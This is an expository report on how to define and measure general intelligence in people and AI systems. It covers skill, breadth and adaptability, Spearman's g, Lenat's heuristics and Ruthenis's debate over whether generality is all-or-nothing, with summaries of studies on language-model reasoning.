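# General intelligence as a degree of adaptability across tasks

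## What is being measured, and the terms needed

General intelligence is the capacity to deal well with many different kinds of problem. People have a good deal of it. A pocket calculator has none, even though it does arithmetic faster than anyone, because it can do nothing else. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for decades about what a machine would need to qualify, and the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) still has no agreed meaning. Much of the argument is between two definitions. Under the first, a machine has general intelligence when it performs as well as people do on all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Under the second, general intelligence is how well a machine copes with tasks that are new to it.

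In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort published definitions by whether the AI can do tasks from the start or can learn to do them. They also sort them by the range of tasks, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important part of what humans can do. The two axes are independent. For example, one family of definitions in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses humans to set the range of tasks but judges a system by its ability to learn. It requires the system to learn any intellectual task a human can learn, with a reasonable amount of experience.

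In this report, a task is a situation with a goal and a way of scoring success. The scope of a claim about generality is the set of tasks the claim covers.

### Three imagined agents

Suppose the scope is a hundred tasks, ten at each of ten levels of difficulty, and a score of 60 out of 100 is a pass.

The specialist plays one board game, a level-nine task, better than any human. It scores close to zero on the other ninety-nine tasks, and practice doesn't change its scores. The well-stocked system has already mastered seventy tasks at the start, seven at each level, but cannot learn the other thirty however long it practices. The quick learner starts with about 15 points on every task, which is too low to pass any of them. After ten hours of practice with each task, it passes every task up to level six and none above.

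| Agent | Passes at first attempt | Passes after ten hours on each task | Where the passes fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 1 | One game at level 9 |
| Well-stocked system | 70 | 70 | Seven tasks at every level |
| Quick learner | 0 | 60 | All of levels 1 to 6 |

Which of the three is the most generally intelligent? The specialist has the best single performance, though few people would call it general. The well-stocked system passes the most tasks, even after the quick learner has practised. On a hundred new tasks of the same difficulty, all unfamiliar to all three, the specialist and the well-stocked system pass none, with or without practice. The quick learner again passes about sixty after ten hours on each.

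Real systems mix these types, but some are close to a single type. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. As Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), neither the machine nor what its builders had learned carried over to anything except similar board games.

### Skill, breadth, adaptability and evenness

The agents come out in different orders because "generally intelligent" can refer to at least four properties.

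Skill is how well a system performs a given task at a given moment. It can be written as s(t, e), the score on task t after an amount of experience e, where experience means the information about the task that the system takes in while learning it. In people, high skill is decent evidence of a broader ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it and probably could have learned other things. Chollet points out that this inference doesn't hold for a machine, because its programmers may have built the skill in.

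Breadth is the share of tasks in the scope on which a system's skill already reaches a stated pass level. The well-stocked system has a breadth of 70 percent. That figure depends on the pass level and the scope. If the scope included only the seventy familiar tasks, breadth would be 100 percent. Breadth also depends on how tasks are divided, since chess could be one task, or three if openings, middle games and endings are counted separately.

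Anyone can check breadth by going down the list of tasks, and for a buyer who knows exactly which jobs need doing, breadth is the property worth paying for. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* objects that a very large collection of narrow abilities can come close to meeting a definition of this kind while lacking whatever the definition was supposed to capture. Adding tasks does not solve this problem because, as Chollet observes, developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare for each one. A test with more tasks therefore measures more skills but still provides little evidence about performance outside the list.

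Adaptability is how quickly and how well a system becomes competent at tasks it has not been prepared for. A learning curve plots performance on one task against experience with it. Its steepness shows how quickly the system learns, and its height shows how well it performs. A system that learns faster may end up performing worse. For example, one learner may reach 60 points in an hour and stall there, while another needs ten hours and ends at 95. A claim that one system is more adaptable than another therefore needs to specify the amount of experience at which they are compared.

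The word "preparation" also needs care, because it includes priors, which are what a system knows or has built in before it meets a task. Priors can include a complete solution. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its programmer had seen such puzzles and worked out how to solve them, so Chollet credits the problem-solving to the programmer. He therefore distinguishes tasks that are new to the system from tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. The second, stricter condition is the one that matters for adaptability, and the formal measures of adaptability try to correct for priors as well as experience.

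Evenness is how regularly a system succeeds on everything up to a given difficulty, rather than passing some hard tasks and failing easier ones. After practice, the quick learner is perfectly even, with a clean cut-off at level six. The well-stocked system is less even because it passes seven of the hardest tasks but fails three of the easiest. Evenness differs from strength, since a system that passed all ten level-one tasks and nothing else would be perfectly even but very weak. Measuring evenness requires ranking tasks by difficulty without using the tested system's own results. If "hard" meant whatever the system got wrong, every system would come out even.

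### Crystallised and fluid intelligence

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a related distinction between two parts of human intelligence. Crystallised intelligence is the use of knowledge and procedures a person has already learned, and fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through new problems with little help from prior learning. Vocabulary tests mostly measure crystallised intelligence, while puzzles that require finding the rule behind a set of abstract shapes mostly measure fluid intelligence.

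An example from Cattell's student John Horn shows how fluid and crystallized intelligence can lead to the same answer. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear a shoe on it, and half of the rest are barefoot. How many shoes are there? Someone who knows algebra writes x for the number of one-legged patients and gets x + 2 × (100 − x)/2 = 100. A child who has never seen algebra might notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, since half of them are barefoot. The one-legged patients also have one shoe each, so the answer must be 100. A marker who sees only the answer cannot tell which method was used. The same difficulty comes up whenever an AI system correctly answers a problem that may have been in its training data.

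Fluid and crystallised intelligence age differently, which is a good reason to treat them as distinct in people. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* summarises how fluid intelligence rises early in life and later falls markedly, while crystallised intelligence levels off and declines much more gently.

Chollet maps crystallised intelligence to skill and fluid intelligence to the ability to acquire skill. The fit is close but imperfect, because a test taker can solve a fluid-reasoning puzzle in a few minutes and then forget it, whereas becoming competent at a new job or game takes longer and depends on retaining what one has learned. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores on-the-spot reasoning separately from storing new information in long-term memory, which is sensible because a system can have one ability without the other. OpenAI's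 language model GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning and 0 out of 10 for memory storage. A system with that profile can work out something new within a session, but its breadth does not grow as a result.

### The general factor, g

In psychology, "general intelligence" often has a statistical meaning that differs from all four properties above. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in several subjects and found that they were all positively correlated. The correlation was 0.67 between French and English, and 0.40 between pitch discrimination and music, the weakest pair. Later test batteries have repeatedly shown the same pattern. As *Binet’s Error* puts it in everyday terms, someone who is better than average on one cognitive test will probably be better than average on the others.

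Researchers usually use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying variables that would reproduce the correlations between test scores. The most general of these variables is called g. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* attributes 40 to 60 percent of the variation in intelligence-test scores to g.

Researchers have long disputed whether g causes the correlations between tests or only summarizes them. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy used in every task. Godfrey Thomson replied that the mind might consist of many small independent units. If each test uses some of these units, and different tests share some of them, all the tests will correlate even if no general capacity exists. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore distinguishes g as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from g as a single capacity, which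 remains a hypothesis.

On either view, one cannot read g off a single individual, because one person's results on one occasion give one score per test and a correlation requires variation between people. A psychologist can estimate only a person's standing on g relative to the other test takers. Nor is g a count of abilities. If everyone in a group got full marks on every test, breadth would be at its maximum, but g would disappear because there would be no differences left to correlate. Chollet compares g to physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and throwing would correlate across people and yield a physical g, but we could not learn from it whether the human body can cope with the surface of Venus.

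The pattern of abilities across a population can differ from the pattern within each of its members. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties do nine tasks of memory and perceptual speed on about a hundred days over roughly six months. This let them test whether a person who was having a good day on one task was also having a good day on the others. The general factor was much weaker within people than between them. On an index where 3 means that all nine tasks share in it equally, the between-person value was 2.93. The within-person value was 2.08, and it fell to 1.06 once the researchers removed gradual trends such as improvement with practice. The participants also differed from one another in how their abilities varied together.

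A correlation across a population is therefore a poor guide to how any one mind works. Individuals may still have a general ability, because a capacity that stayed constant from day to day would not show up in daily fluctuations.

The same caution applies to AI models. Krakauer treated models as test takers and benchmarks, which are standard test sets, as the tests. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single component accounted for 90 percent of the variation, well above the human figure. But Krakauer notes that the correlations are pushed up because the models were released in sequence, each meant to improve on earlier ones, and were trained on overlapping collections of text. A series of systems, each with a larger stock of skills than the last, would produce much the same result even if none of them could learn a new task.

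### Thresholds and quantities

A quantity puts cases in order, and a threshold on that quantity divides them into two groups. For example, body temperature is a quantity, and a doctor who calls anything above 38 °C a fever is applying a threshold to it. The threshold is useful for deciding whom to treat, but temperature still varies by degree.

A human-level bar is a threshold, so a system counts as generally intelligent only if it matches people on all, or nearly all, of a list of tasks. A graded notion treats general intelligence as a quantity that systems have more or less of, with no built-in pass mark. The two can be combined. Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but they measure it with a score that adds up ten cognitive abilities worth 10 percent each. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with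 AGI at 100. Chollet starts from the graded notion, writing that general intelligence is "not a binary property", but he also wants researchers to aim for a definite threshold within a chosen scope.

Adding a pass mark to a graded notion is easy, but choosing what to grade is harder, because an agent can pass on one quantity and fail on another at the same mark. If the mark for the three agents is 50 passes out of a hundred, only the well-stocked system passes on the original tasks at first attempt, and only the quick learner passes on the fresh tasks with ten hours of practice for each.

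## Generality as producing heuristics for new situations

One long-standing proposal is that the imagined quick learner improves at unfamiliar tasks by acquiring heuristics as it practises, and that general intelligence is the ability to produce heuristics for unfamiliar problems. A heuristic is guidance about which actions are promising or unpromising in a kind of situation, though following it doesn't guarantee success. One heuristic in chess is to bring the knights out early.

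A good heuristic can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to search. A problem that takes ten steps, with ten options at each step, has ten billion possible sequences. A heuristic that narrows each step to two options leaves 1,024.

### Lenat's account of heuristics

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed one of the early theories of heuristics. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), he first defined a heuristic as knowledge that can suggest plausible actions or warn against implausible ones, then found this definition too weak. Anyone can explain a discovery afterwards by citing a maxim such as "combine two operations and study the result", but the maxim is nearly useless as advice. Someone with a hundred operations has ten thousand ordered pairs to try, and every result is another operation to combine. Lenat called this sort of maxim an explosive. His usable version adds the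 conditions that the outputs of one operation are often valid inputs for the other, that both have proved valuable, and that there is some further link between them.

A heuristic has to specify the situations it fits. Drawing a diagram is an excellent way to check a conjecture in plane geometry, but it is misleading in real analysis, because almost any curve a person draws is smooth and many of the functions studied there are not. Going through a list of known counterexamples works better in that field.

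Lenat described heuristics as "compiled hindsight", meaning they record what would have helped in past cases. They help in new cases only if similar situations call for similar actions. He thought this assumption was often false in detail but still useful to act on.

His program AM showed how much a program can discover using heuristics drawn from hindsight. AM explored elementary mathematics, starting with 243 heuristics and about a hundred concepts from set theory. One heuristic recommended looking at the cases where a function gives an extreme result. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, it led AM to collect numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. AM later found the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which says that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It also found Goldbach's conjecture that every even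 number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Then AM began to do poorly. Its heuristics were all about sets, and in number theory they led it to define more and more useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. When Lenat added concepts from plane geometry, the same thing happened until AM had heuristics specific to geometry. He concluded that a new field needs new heuristics.

### A generator of heuristics

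AM could use heuristics but could not make the ones it lacked. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis describes general intelligence in terms of this missing ability, as a "heuristics generator", a part of the mind that quickly settles on guidelines for doing well in a given environment without much trial and error.

The same essay describes general intelligence in four other ways. It is the ability to navigate any environment by building and manipulating mathematical objects that represent it. It is also a principled way of drawing on everything one knows about the world, so that a surprising fact can affect one's plans as soon as one learns it. The other two descriptions are agency, which means solving the problem at hand instead of replaying a stored solution, and autonomy, which means staying on course while moving between environments and levels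 of detail. Ruthenis finds a goal in all five descriptions, since heuristics for doing well are meaningless without a standard for doing well. The heuristics description is probably the easiest to test, because an observer can compare performance with and without the heuristics and count the trials it took to find them.

In reply to a critic, Ruthenis imagines a person who has forgotten everything about noughts and crosses. The person is told the rules and has an hour to think before playing a few games against a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects the person to win comfortably, without relying mainly on practice games in their head. The person would first study the rules and see, before making even an imaginary move, that the centre is a good square to take. It lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and an edge square on two.

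Ruthenis also believes that a system either has this ability or lacks it, but the description works just as well if the ability comes in degrees.

### The definition and its parts

Under this definition, a system is generally intelligent to the extent that it can use few resources to produce effective heuristics across a wide range of situations that are new to it. A heuristic is effective to the extent that it raises the system's score. Resources include trials, time and computation, and a system can often use less of one by using more of another. The noughts-and-crosses player, for example, uses no trials but thinks for an hour.

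A lookup table that listed the right action for every situation in the scope would count as general if the situations did not have to be new. Lenat treats tables as an extreme of specialisation. As a heuristic applies to fewer cases, a graph of its usefulness narrows to a spike.

Exhaustive search would count as general intelligence if there were no limit on computation. A program that tries all ten billion sequences in the ten-step problem will find the answer, and the same approach works on any problem with a finite number of options. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an online essay about what might underlie general intelligence, rules out random search for this reason.

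Effectiveness matters because rules are easy to generate. Lenat estimated that a typical AM heuristic had about 20 blanks, with around 100 possible entries for each. That makes 10^40 well-formed heuristics for elementary mathematics alone, and nearly all of them would either never apply or do nothing relevant. Range also matters. A program that could quickly work out good openings for any rearrangement of the chess pieces would produce new heuristics with little computation, but only for chess.

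Finally, the system must produce the heuristic itself. A good score alone does not show this, because it could come from a lucky guess or a strategy that a person supplied. A heuristic applies to a kind of situation, so a system that has produced one should do better on the next case of that kind, or solve it with less work. A tester can check this by setting a second case, which must come in the same session if the system keeps nothing between sessions.

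### Hard cases

A student who solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 with the quadratic formula is applying a method from the textbook, not producing a heuristic, even if those particular numbers are new. If the problem is instead about fencing a field, and the student realises that a quadratic equation describes it, the student has contributed a way of recognising problems that the formula can solve. This deserves less credit if the teacher has already set ten problems about fields.

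A spider can instinctively fit its web to a gap it has never encountered, but it uses a method it inherited and adjusts only the measurements. Under the definition, the spider shows little generality, however good the web. An animal that tries an unfamiliar fruit, falls ill and avoids that fruit from then on has produced a heuristic from one trial, though only within a narrow range.

Ruthenis argues that animals learn new concepts only through this sort of contact, whereas people can also learn from a description. The commenter cfoster0 replied that animals also learn by watching others and by building mental models. On that view, the difference is that animals lack language and the culture that comes with it, so we need not suppose that humans also have a special method of planning. The noughts-and-crosses test cannot settle the dispute, because nobody can explain the rules to an animal.

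Ruthenis's longest example is a language model given an invented variable name. Told that vulpnftj equals −1, the model correctly computes 3 + vulpnftj as 2, although that string almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training text. Ruthenis is unimpressed by this correct use of new information, because the model may only be filling in a ready-made template with one field for a variable's name and another for its value.

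### Retrieving a template or making a heuristic

Ruthenis extended this explanation to everything language models did in 2023, describing the templates as arranged in trees. In the tree for mathematics, the template for variable names is under one for arithmetic equations, which is under one for equations of any kind, and a template for mathematical reasoning in general is near the top. Philosophy and literary analysis have their own trees. A prompt selects some templates and supplies the details. On this account, training built the trees, and the model cannot add to them.

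In 2024, Chollet held that making a new heuristic differs in kind from filling in a very abstract template. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, he described language models as stores of millions of small programs that a prompt can call up. With the right training data, he argued, such a store could reach any level of skill at a given task but could not adapt to novelty. He made an exception for o3, an OpenAI model that writes out long chains of reasoning. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he credited o3 with generating and running its own programs, written as reasoning steps in ordinary language. Some later models have written their own solvers and notations for unfamiliar games.

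Some test results fit the idea that models rely on a fixed store of methods. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested language models on designing finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols one at a time and accept or reject it. The models succeeded when a rule concerned only the positions of symbols, a familiar type of exercise. When a problem combined such rules with restrictions on order, every model failed under direct prompting. This is evidence that the models' methods did not extend to the new combination. It is weaker evidence that the models had only stored methods, since people who have just learned two techniques can also fail to combine them.

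The opposite answer is that the difference is only one of degree. The more abstract a template is, the less it specifies and the more work remains to fill it in. The remaining work ranges from almost none, with a template for variable names, to nearly all of it, with one for mathematical reasoning in general.

Lenat proposed filling slots to make new heuristics. In a worked example, a program keeps two lists for each concept, one of the concepts that define it and one of the concepts that promising conjectures connect to it. The program detects that entries on the first list usually appear on the second as well, and records this as a general expectation. It then looks for conjectures linking each new concept to the concepts in its definition. Lenat argued that such heuristics would have led AM to prefer the fundamental theorem of arithmetic to Goldbach's conjecture, because primes are defined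 through division, and the theorem is about multiplication while the conjecture is about addition.

A model may also get its template from the prompt. In an example from *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), the prompt rewrites "the program was translated by a compiler" as "translated (a compiler, the program)", and the model then converts a sentence about a dog and a cat into the same form. The model seems to have inferred the template from one example, so it is hard to say whether it retrieved a heuristic or made a new one.

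In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) found what look like both processes in a single model. They took a standard puzzle about moving stacked blocks into a target arrangement and disguised it by changing the names but not the rules, so that "pick up" might become "attack". QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, solved 96 percent of the ordinary puzzles and about a third of those disguised with the first set of names.

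When the new names were random strings, the model recognised the puzzle and translated the names back, using about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. With other names, the researchers saw no sign of recognition, and successful solutions typically took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens. As the model reasoned, its internal representations of the actions changed. By about 7,000 tokens, its representation of "attack" had become much more similar to those of the words that meant picking up a block in other versions. When the researchers inserted these later representations early in the reasoning, accuracy rose to as much as 43 percent.

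The worst sets of names were those that suggested a coherent story of their own, such as a court case or a year of gardening. In this experiment, working out what the names meant took seven to ten times as many tokens as recognising the puzzle. But the model probably already knew the puzzle in its ordinary form, and building a new representation of it is a smaller achievement than inventing a strategy.

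The main remaining disagreement is whether a system can add to its own stock of templates. Even a fixed stock can produce many heuristics, because its parts combine. Lenat's 10^40 possible heuristics all come from 20 blanks with 100 possible entries each. Ruthenis accepts that a big enough tree might eventually become full general intelligence, but expects this to require prohibitive amounts of data and computation. In *A Bear Case*, from March 2025, Ruthenis still did not expect any known line of progress to lead to AGI. The disagreement is then about how much data and computation a system needs and what range of situations it can handle. An observer can measure both, and they matter more than whether a result was "retrieved" or "made".

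### One method or many

Two quite different designs could produce heuristics. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* calls general intelligence compact if a single method, not assembled from narrower ones, works efficiently on real-world problems. General intelligence is an ensemble if it consists of many narrow methods, along with some way of choosing between them, building new ones and combining their results. According to the essay, if one compact method makes all of a system's predictions, improving it in one field should help in the others, whereas an ensemble would have to learn each field separately.

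The essay favours the ensemble for humans, mainly on evidence from vision. Damage to one region of the brain can leave adults unable to tell faces apart, although they can still distinguish other objects. A much rarer condition impairs the recognition of other objects but spares faces. Face recognition itself becomes more specialised during infancy. Babies of six months tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. In another study, white infants recognised faces from four racial groups at three months but only from their own group at nine months. The essay argues that a fully general method for recognising faces would not narrow like this.

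These findings are second-hand, since they come from a lecture and a Wikipedia article. They are also better evidence about finished skills than about the process that creates them, since a single general learning process would probably also become tuned to one group of faces if it saw few others. The essay itself mentions that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille, which suggests that learning is flexible.

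*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) found that even for a single skill, simple arithmetic, four language models combine many heuristics rather than using a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers. For 226 − 68, one neuron promotes results between 150 and 180, while others respond to other features of the numbers. Each makes 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the answer.

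*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to the invented variable. Small networks were trained on symbols whose meanings changed with every sequence. Each sequence listed facts about a mathematical group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two, such as the hours on a clock face under addition. The network then had to complete a fact it had not seen. It was nearly always right, even with groups that were absent from its training, and it relied on several techniques. Given ab = c, for example, it tended to answer c for ba, and it could also use other facts to eliminate possible answers. Its accuracy collapsed on structures that lack most of the rules that hold in groups.

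General and narrow methods can also coexist. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a network to follow chains such as w = j, j = k, k = 2 and report the value of w. The network first learned to pick a number from the opening lines of the program, which gave 56 percent accuracy. Later it learned to trace the chain and exceeded 99.9 percent, but it kept the shortcut and overrode it only when necessary.

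An ensemble can handle new cases, but its range depends on whether it can build new methods. A reader of the essay on compactness replied that some ensembles create narrow methods as they need them, while others are largely confined to the ones they already have. The reader thought this was the more important distinction for many purposes, and that an ensemble that got better at building methods would improve across many fields at once, much as a compact system would. The essay's author answered that they had mainly had in mind ensembles that create methods as needed.

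A definition based on behaviour need not specify how a system works internally. If one system applies a single method to a hundred new tasks and another builds a separate method for each, they count as equally intelligent under the definition as long as they reach the same scores with the same resources. A system with a fixed set of methods will fall behind once the tasks differ enough from those it was built for, and people will be able to see this from its scores without examining its workings.

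Ruthenis doubts that this would be visible in practice. A model might play a newly invented game well only because the game resembles several in its training data and a blend of their strategies is enough. Nobody knows how to measure that resemblance reliably, so Ruthenis would rather have tools for inspecting the model itself. This is a serious problem for choosing test tasks, but it does not count against the definition, because a game that a model can play well by blending known strategies is hardly new to it.

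## Whether generality is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree

Grading systems by how well they produce heuristics assumes that this ability comes in degrees, which Ruthenis denies. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that a system either is a general intelligence or isn't, "with nothing in-between", and that crossing the line changes both how it works and how much it can do. On this view, rising scores among systems below the line show only that they have more ready-made methods.

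The argument has four steps:

1. Some capacities are all-or-nothing, as Turing-completeness is in computing.
2. People have a capacity of this sort, because they can model any mathematical object.
3. Any agent living in a world larger than its own mind needs the same capacity.
4. A system therefore has general intelligence or lacks it.

Commenters on the essay accepted that Turing-completeness is all-or-nothing but disputed what Ruthenis concluded from it. Ruthenis had also defended the view against a critic in January 2023, in the comments on the post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*.

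### The comparison with computers

A set of rules for manipulating symbols is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given unlimited time and memory. Nearly all programming languages meet this standard, but a simple pocket calculator does not. A system that falls just short of it can never run some programs, rather than being slightly worse at all of them. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence has a similar dividing line, and that perhaps only one kind of design can cross it. Probability theory is the precedent for the second idea, because a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning leave only one set of rules.

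The commenter cfoster0 replied that Turing-completeness is an extremely low bar. Even Rule 110 meets it, though it only recolours a row of black and white cells based on each cell and its two neighbours. General-purpose computers met it decades ago without becoming intelligent, and their later gains came mostly from more memory and better programs. If minds have a similar threshold, AI may also have crossed it long ago.

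Ruthenis answered that Turing-completeness is necessary but not sufficient, because a general intelligence must also be able to plan with any model it builds, even a model of something entirely new, without a period of trial and error. But cfoster0 pointed out that researchers have combined the two in many ways. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent, plans with every computable model of its surroundings. As far as cfoster0 knew, practical approximations to AIXI had brought no great improvement, and the larger gains had come from accumulating good concepts and heuristics.

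AIXI is as general as an agent can be, but no real computer could run it. Ruthenis evidently has a different kind of generality in mind and wants a system that derives heuristics efficiently. Efficiency comes in degrees, so once it is part of the definition, the comparison with Turing-completeness no longer gives a reason to expect a sharp line between general and non-general systems.

### Whether people can model anything

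Ruthenis's case for human universality starts from chunking, which means treating many things as one. People treat a long sequence of chess moves as a strategy, for example, and a mass of traders as a market. The new object follows different rules from its parts, as a ball does from its particles, and people learn those rules too. Ruthenis argues that if mathematics can describe everything, then people can in principle understand everything, using pen and paper for whatever they can't hold in their heads.

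The supporting evidence is that nobody has yet found anything people cannot model. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks this apparent generality is an illusion. In remarks quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he said that we are general over the problems we can imagine, but "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine". A commenter on Ruthenis's essay likewise asked how anyone would know if human understanding had limits.

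Ruthenis's partial answer is that we could see a process's effects even if we could not understand the process. If human minds had a limited range, we might see octopuses repeatedly get what they want through sequences of actions that nobody could explain. In practice, people can usually work out what an animal is doing and why it succeeds.

This is a reasonable reply, but cfoster0 explained the same evidence differently. People once found animals and the universe very puzzling, and these became less puzzling because language let people pool their observations and improve their tools over many generations. This gradual process doesn't require each person to have crossed a threshold that other animals have not. It also makes it unclear what is supposed to be universal. If understanding quantum mechanics takes notebooks, instruments and centuries of other people's work, the capacity to understand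 it may belong more to a civilisation than to an individual brain.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis considers brains extremely general and describes them as approximate Turing machines, able in theory to learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He says the same of large AI models. He therefore puts people and language models in the same class, whereas Ruthenis uses the comparison with Turing machines to separate them.

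### Whether every agent needs this capacity

An agent cannot hold a complete copy of the world in its mind, so it must use simplified models. Such models can work because the world has regularities at many levels, from particles to politics. Ruthenis argues that an agent can never know in advance what the next level will be like, so it must be able to model anything.

Animals are a problem for this argument. A crow is much smaller than its world and does well in it. As cfoster0 noted, working memory and flexible learning are useful to animals even without language. Agents need to model the regularities that affect them, and an agent that meets more kinds of regularity needs a wider range of models. This is a reason to expect greater generality to be a greater advantage, but it doesn't show that every agent must be fully general.

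### Limited memory and time

No physical object is strictly Turing-complete, because the definition assumes unlimited memory. One commenter could see a binary difference between minds only by imagining infinite memory and, in effect, infinite speed. Among actual minds, it seemed to the commenter that either humans lacked the property or most animals and language models had it.

A universal method can have a limited range when the device running it has limited memory. For example, one can check whether the brackets in a formula match by starting at zero, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The brackets match if the count never falls below zero and finishes at zero. This method works for any formula, however deeply nested, but a device that stores the count in three bits can handle only seven levels of nesting, while one with ten bits can handle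 1,023. A device either has the method or lacks it, but the depth of nesting it can handle is a matter of degree. On formulas nested eight deep, the three-bit device would do worse than a device that had memorised many correct examples.

People have limits of the same kind. Another commenter observed that the conscious, flexible part of the mind can reliably follow a procedure for only tens of steps. LeCun similarly says that people play chess badly because they cannot remember enough positions to search through the possibilities. Ruthenis accepts that people have such limits but calls them merely quantitative. But the size of these limits determines which problems a real system can solve, so it matters when comparing two of them.

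### A threshold without a jump

One commenter on the essay accepted that universality is binary but rejected the conclusion. On this account, underlying variables such as the complexity and generality of a system's heuristics grow fairly continuously, and the system becomes universal when they pass some level, but its abilities need not jump at that point. The commenter thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 had already passed that level.

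Another commenter compared general intelligence to the sum of a geometric series, a + ar + ar² + .... For r below 1, the total is a/(1 − r), which is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when it is 0.8 and 10a when it is 0.9. At r = 1, the total becomes infinite. In one reading, a system starts with a single heuristic, and each heuristic leads, on average, to the discovery of r more. Below r = 1, any increase in r still raises the total number of heuristics, and the same increase raises it more when r is closer to 1.

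The threshold also matters less over short periods. With a = 1, a system just below it (r = 0.99) has about 9.6 heuristics after ten terms, and one just above it (r = 1.01) has about 10.5. After a thousand terms, the totals are about 100 and 2.1 million. A real threshold could therefore be hard to detect in a short test, even if its long-run effect is enormous.

Ruthenis expects the long-run effects to appear quickly, because a system above the threshold can build new concepts from its own earlier ones and so keep improving by itself, while a system below it needs outside feedback to refine its heuristics. The commenter who accepted binary universality agreed that this could create a new feedback loop, but noted that others already existed, since AI was helping researchers build better AI. The commenter saw no clear reason why the new loop should be much stronger, and added that the discussion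 was now about a change in how fast ability grows rather than a jump in ability.

Ruthenis responded that thinking is faster than experimenting, so a system that could make discoveries from existing data would outpace human science. Ruthenis cited protein folding, where AI programs had found better methods than people had devised by hand. This shows that data can contain more than people have extracted from it. But those programs were narrow, so their success doesn't show that the extra speed depends on general intelligence.

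### "Weak" general intelligence

Ruthenis accepts that a mind can have the general mechanism and still perform poorly. It may give the mechanism little computing power, use it only occasionally, let instincts override it, or lack skill in directing it. People vary in all these ways. They differ in working memory, they often act without concentrating, and modern humans spent thousands of years hunting and gathering before they built civilisations. In a "weak" general intelligence, specialised heuristics would determine most of the behaviour, and the general mechanism would contribute almost nothing.

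In a footnote to the essay, Ruthenis imagines an AI that can rewrite its own mental routines as it likes, supervised by a second AI whose only job is to delete any routine for programming perfectly in Python. Ruthenis says the combined system would be "less general" than the first AI alone, even though its general mechanism is intact. So Ruthenis, too, sometimes treats the generality of a whole mind as a matter of degree, and applies the all-or-nothing claim only to a mechanism inside it.

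This removes most of the conflict with a graded definition based on behaviour. Two systems could both contain the mechanism and differ a thousandfold in how well they handle new tasks. A system without the mechanism could also outperform a weak system that has it, as the memorised bracket patterns outperform the three-bit counter. In both cases we can ask which system is more adaptable, and the answer depends on performance.

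The allowance also makes the binary claim harder to test. Ruthenis says that outside observers would struggle to tell a weak general intelligence from a very advanced system that isn't one. In the January 2023 exchange, the critic asked what observation could show that a seemingly universal system was not universal. The critic's example was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model of the time, with an open-ended goal and the ability to delegate work to copies of itself. The critic asked how Ruthenis had decided that this was not already a general intelligence, and suspected that one could build a general intelligence in Ruthenis's sense from that model, though one too expensive to be worth using.

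Ruthenis replied that it was hard to name a test without being tempted to change the standard afterwards. Later in 2023, Ruthenis put the chance that GPT-4 was a weak general intelligence below 2 percent, mainly for theoretical reasons. Observers could at least roughly check one prediction of the theory, that the first general system will be powerful almost from the start. Ruthenis expects this because developers already train models with far more computation than the mechanism would need. A commenter on the essay predicted instead that a good test of fluid intelligence would find a modest amount in existing models and steady improvement in later ones.

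### Three proposed tests

The participants came up with several tests, and Ruthenis had doubts about each of them.

One test uses an invented board game, about as complex as chess, that the model has never seen. The tester explains the rules in text, with pictures if the model can read them. Ruthenis predicted that a system without general intelligence would play worse than an average person learning the game the same way. If a system passed and did not then "explode", meaning improve itself very rapidly, Ruthenis would consider the view refuted, unless its developers had deliberately trained it to be short-sighted or something similar. But the participants would first need to agree on a minimum complexity and on how different the game must be from existing ones. Ruthenis did not expect to trust any measure of that difference.

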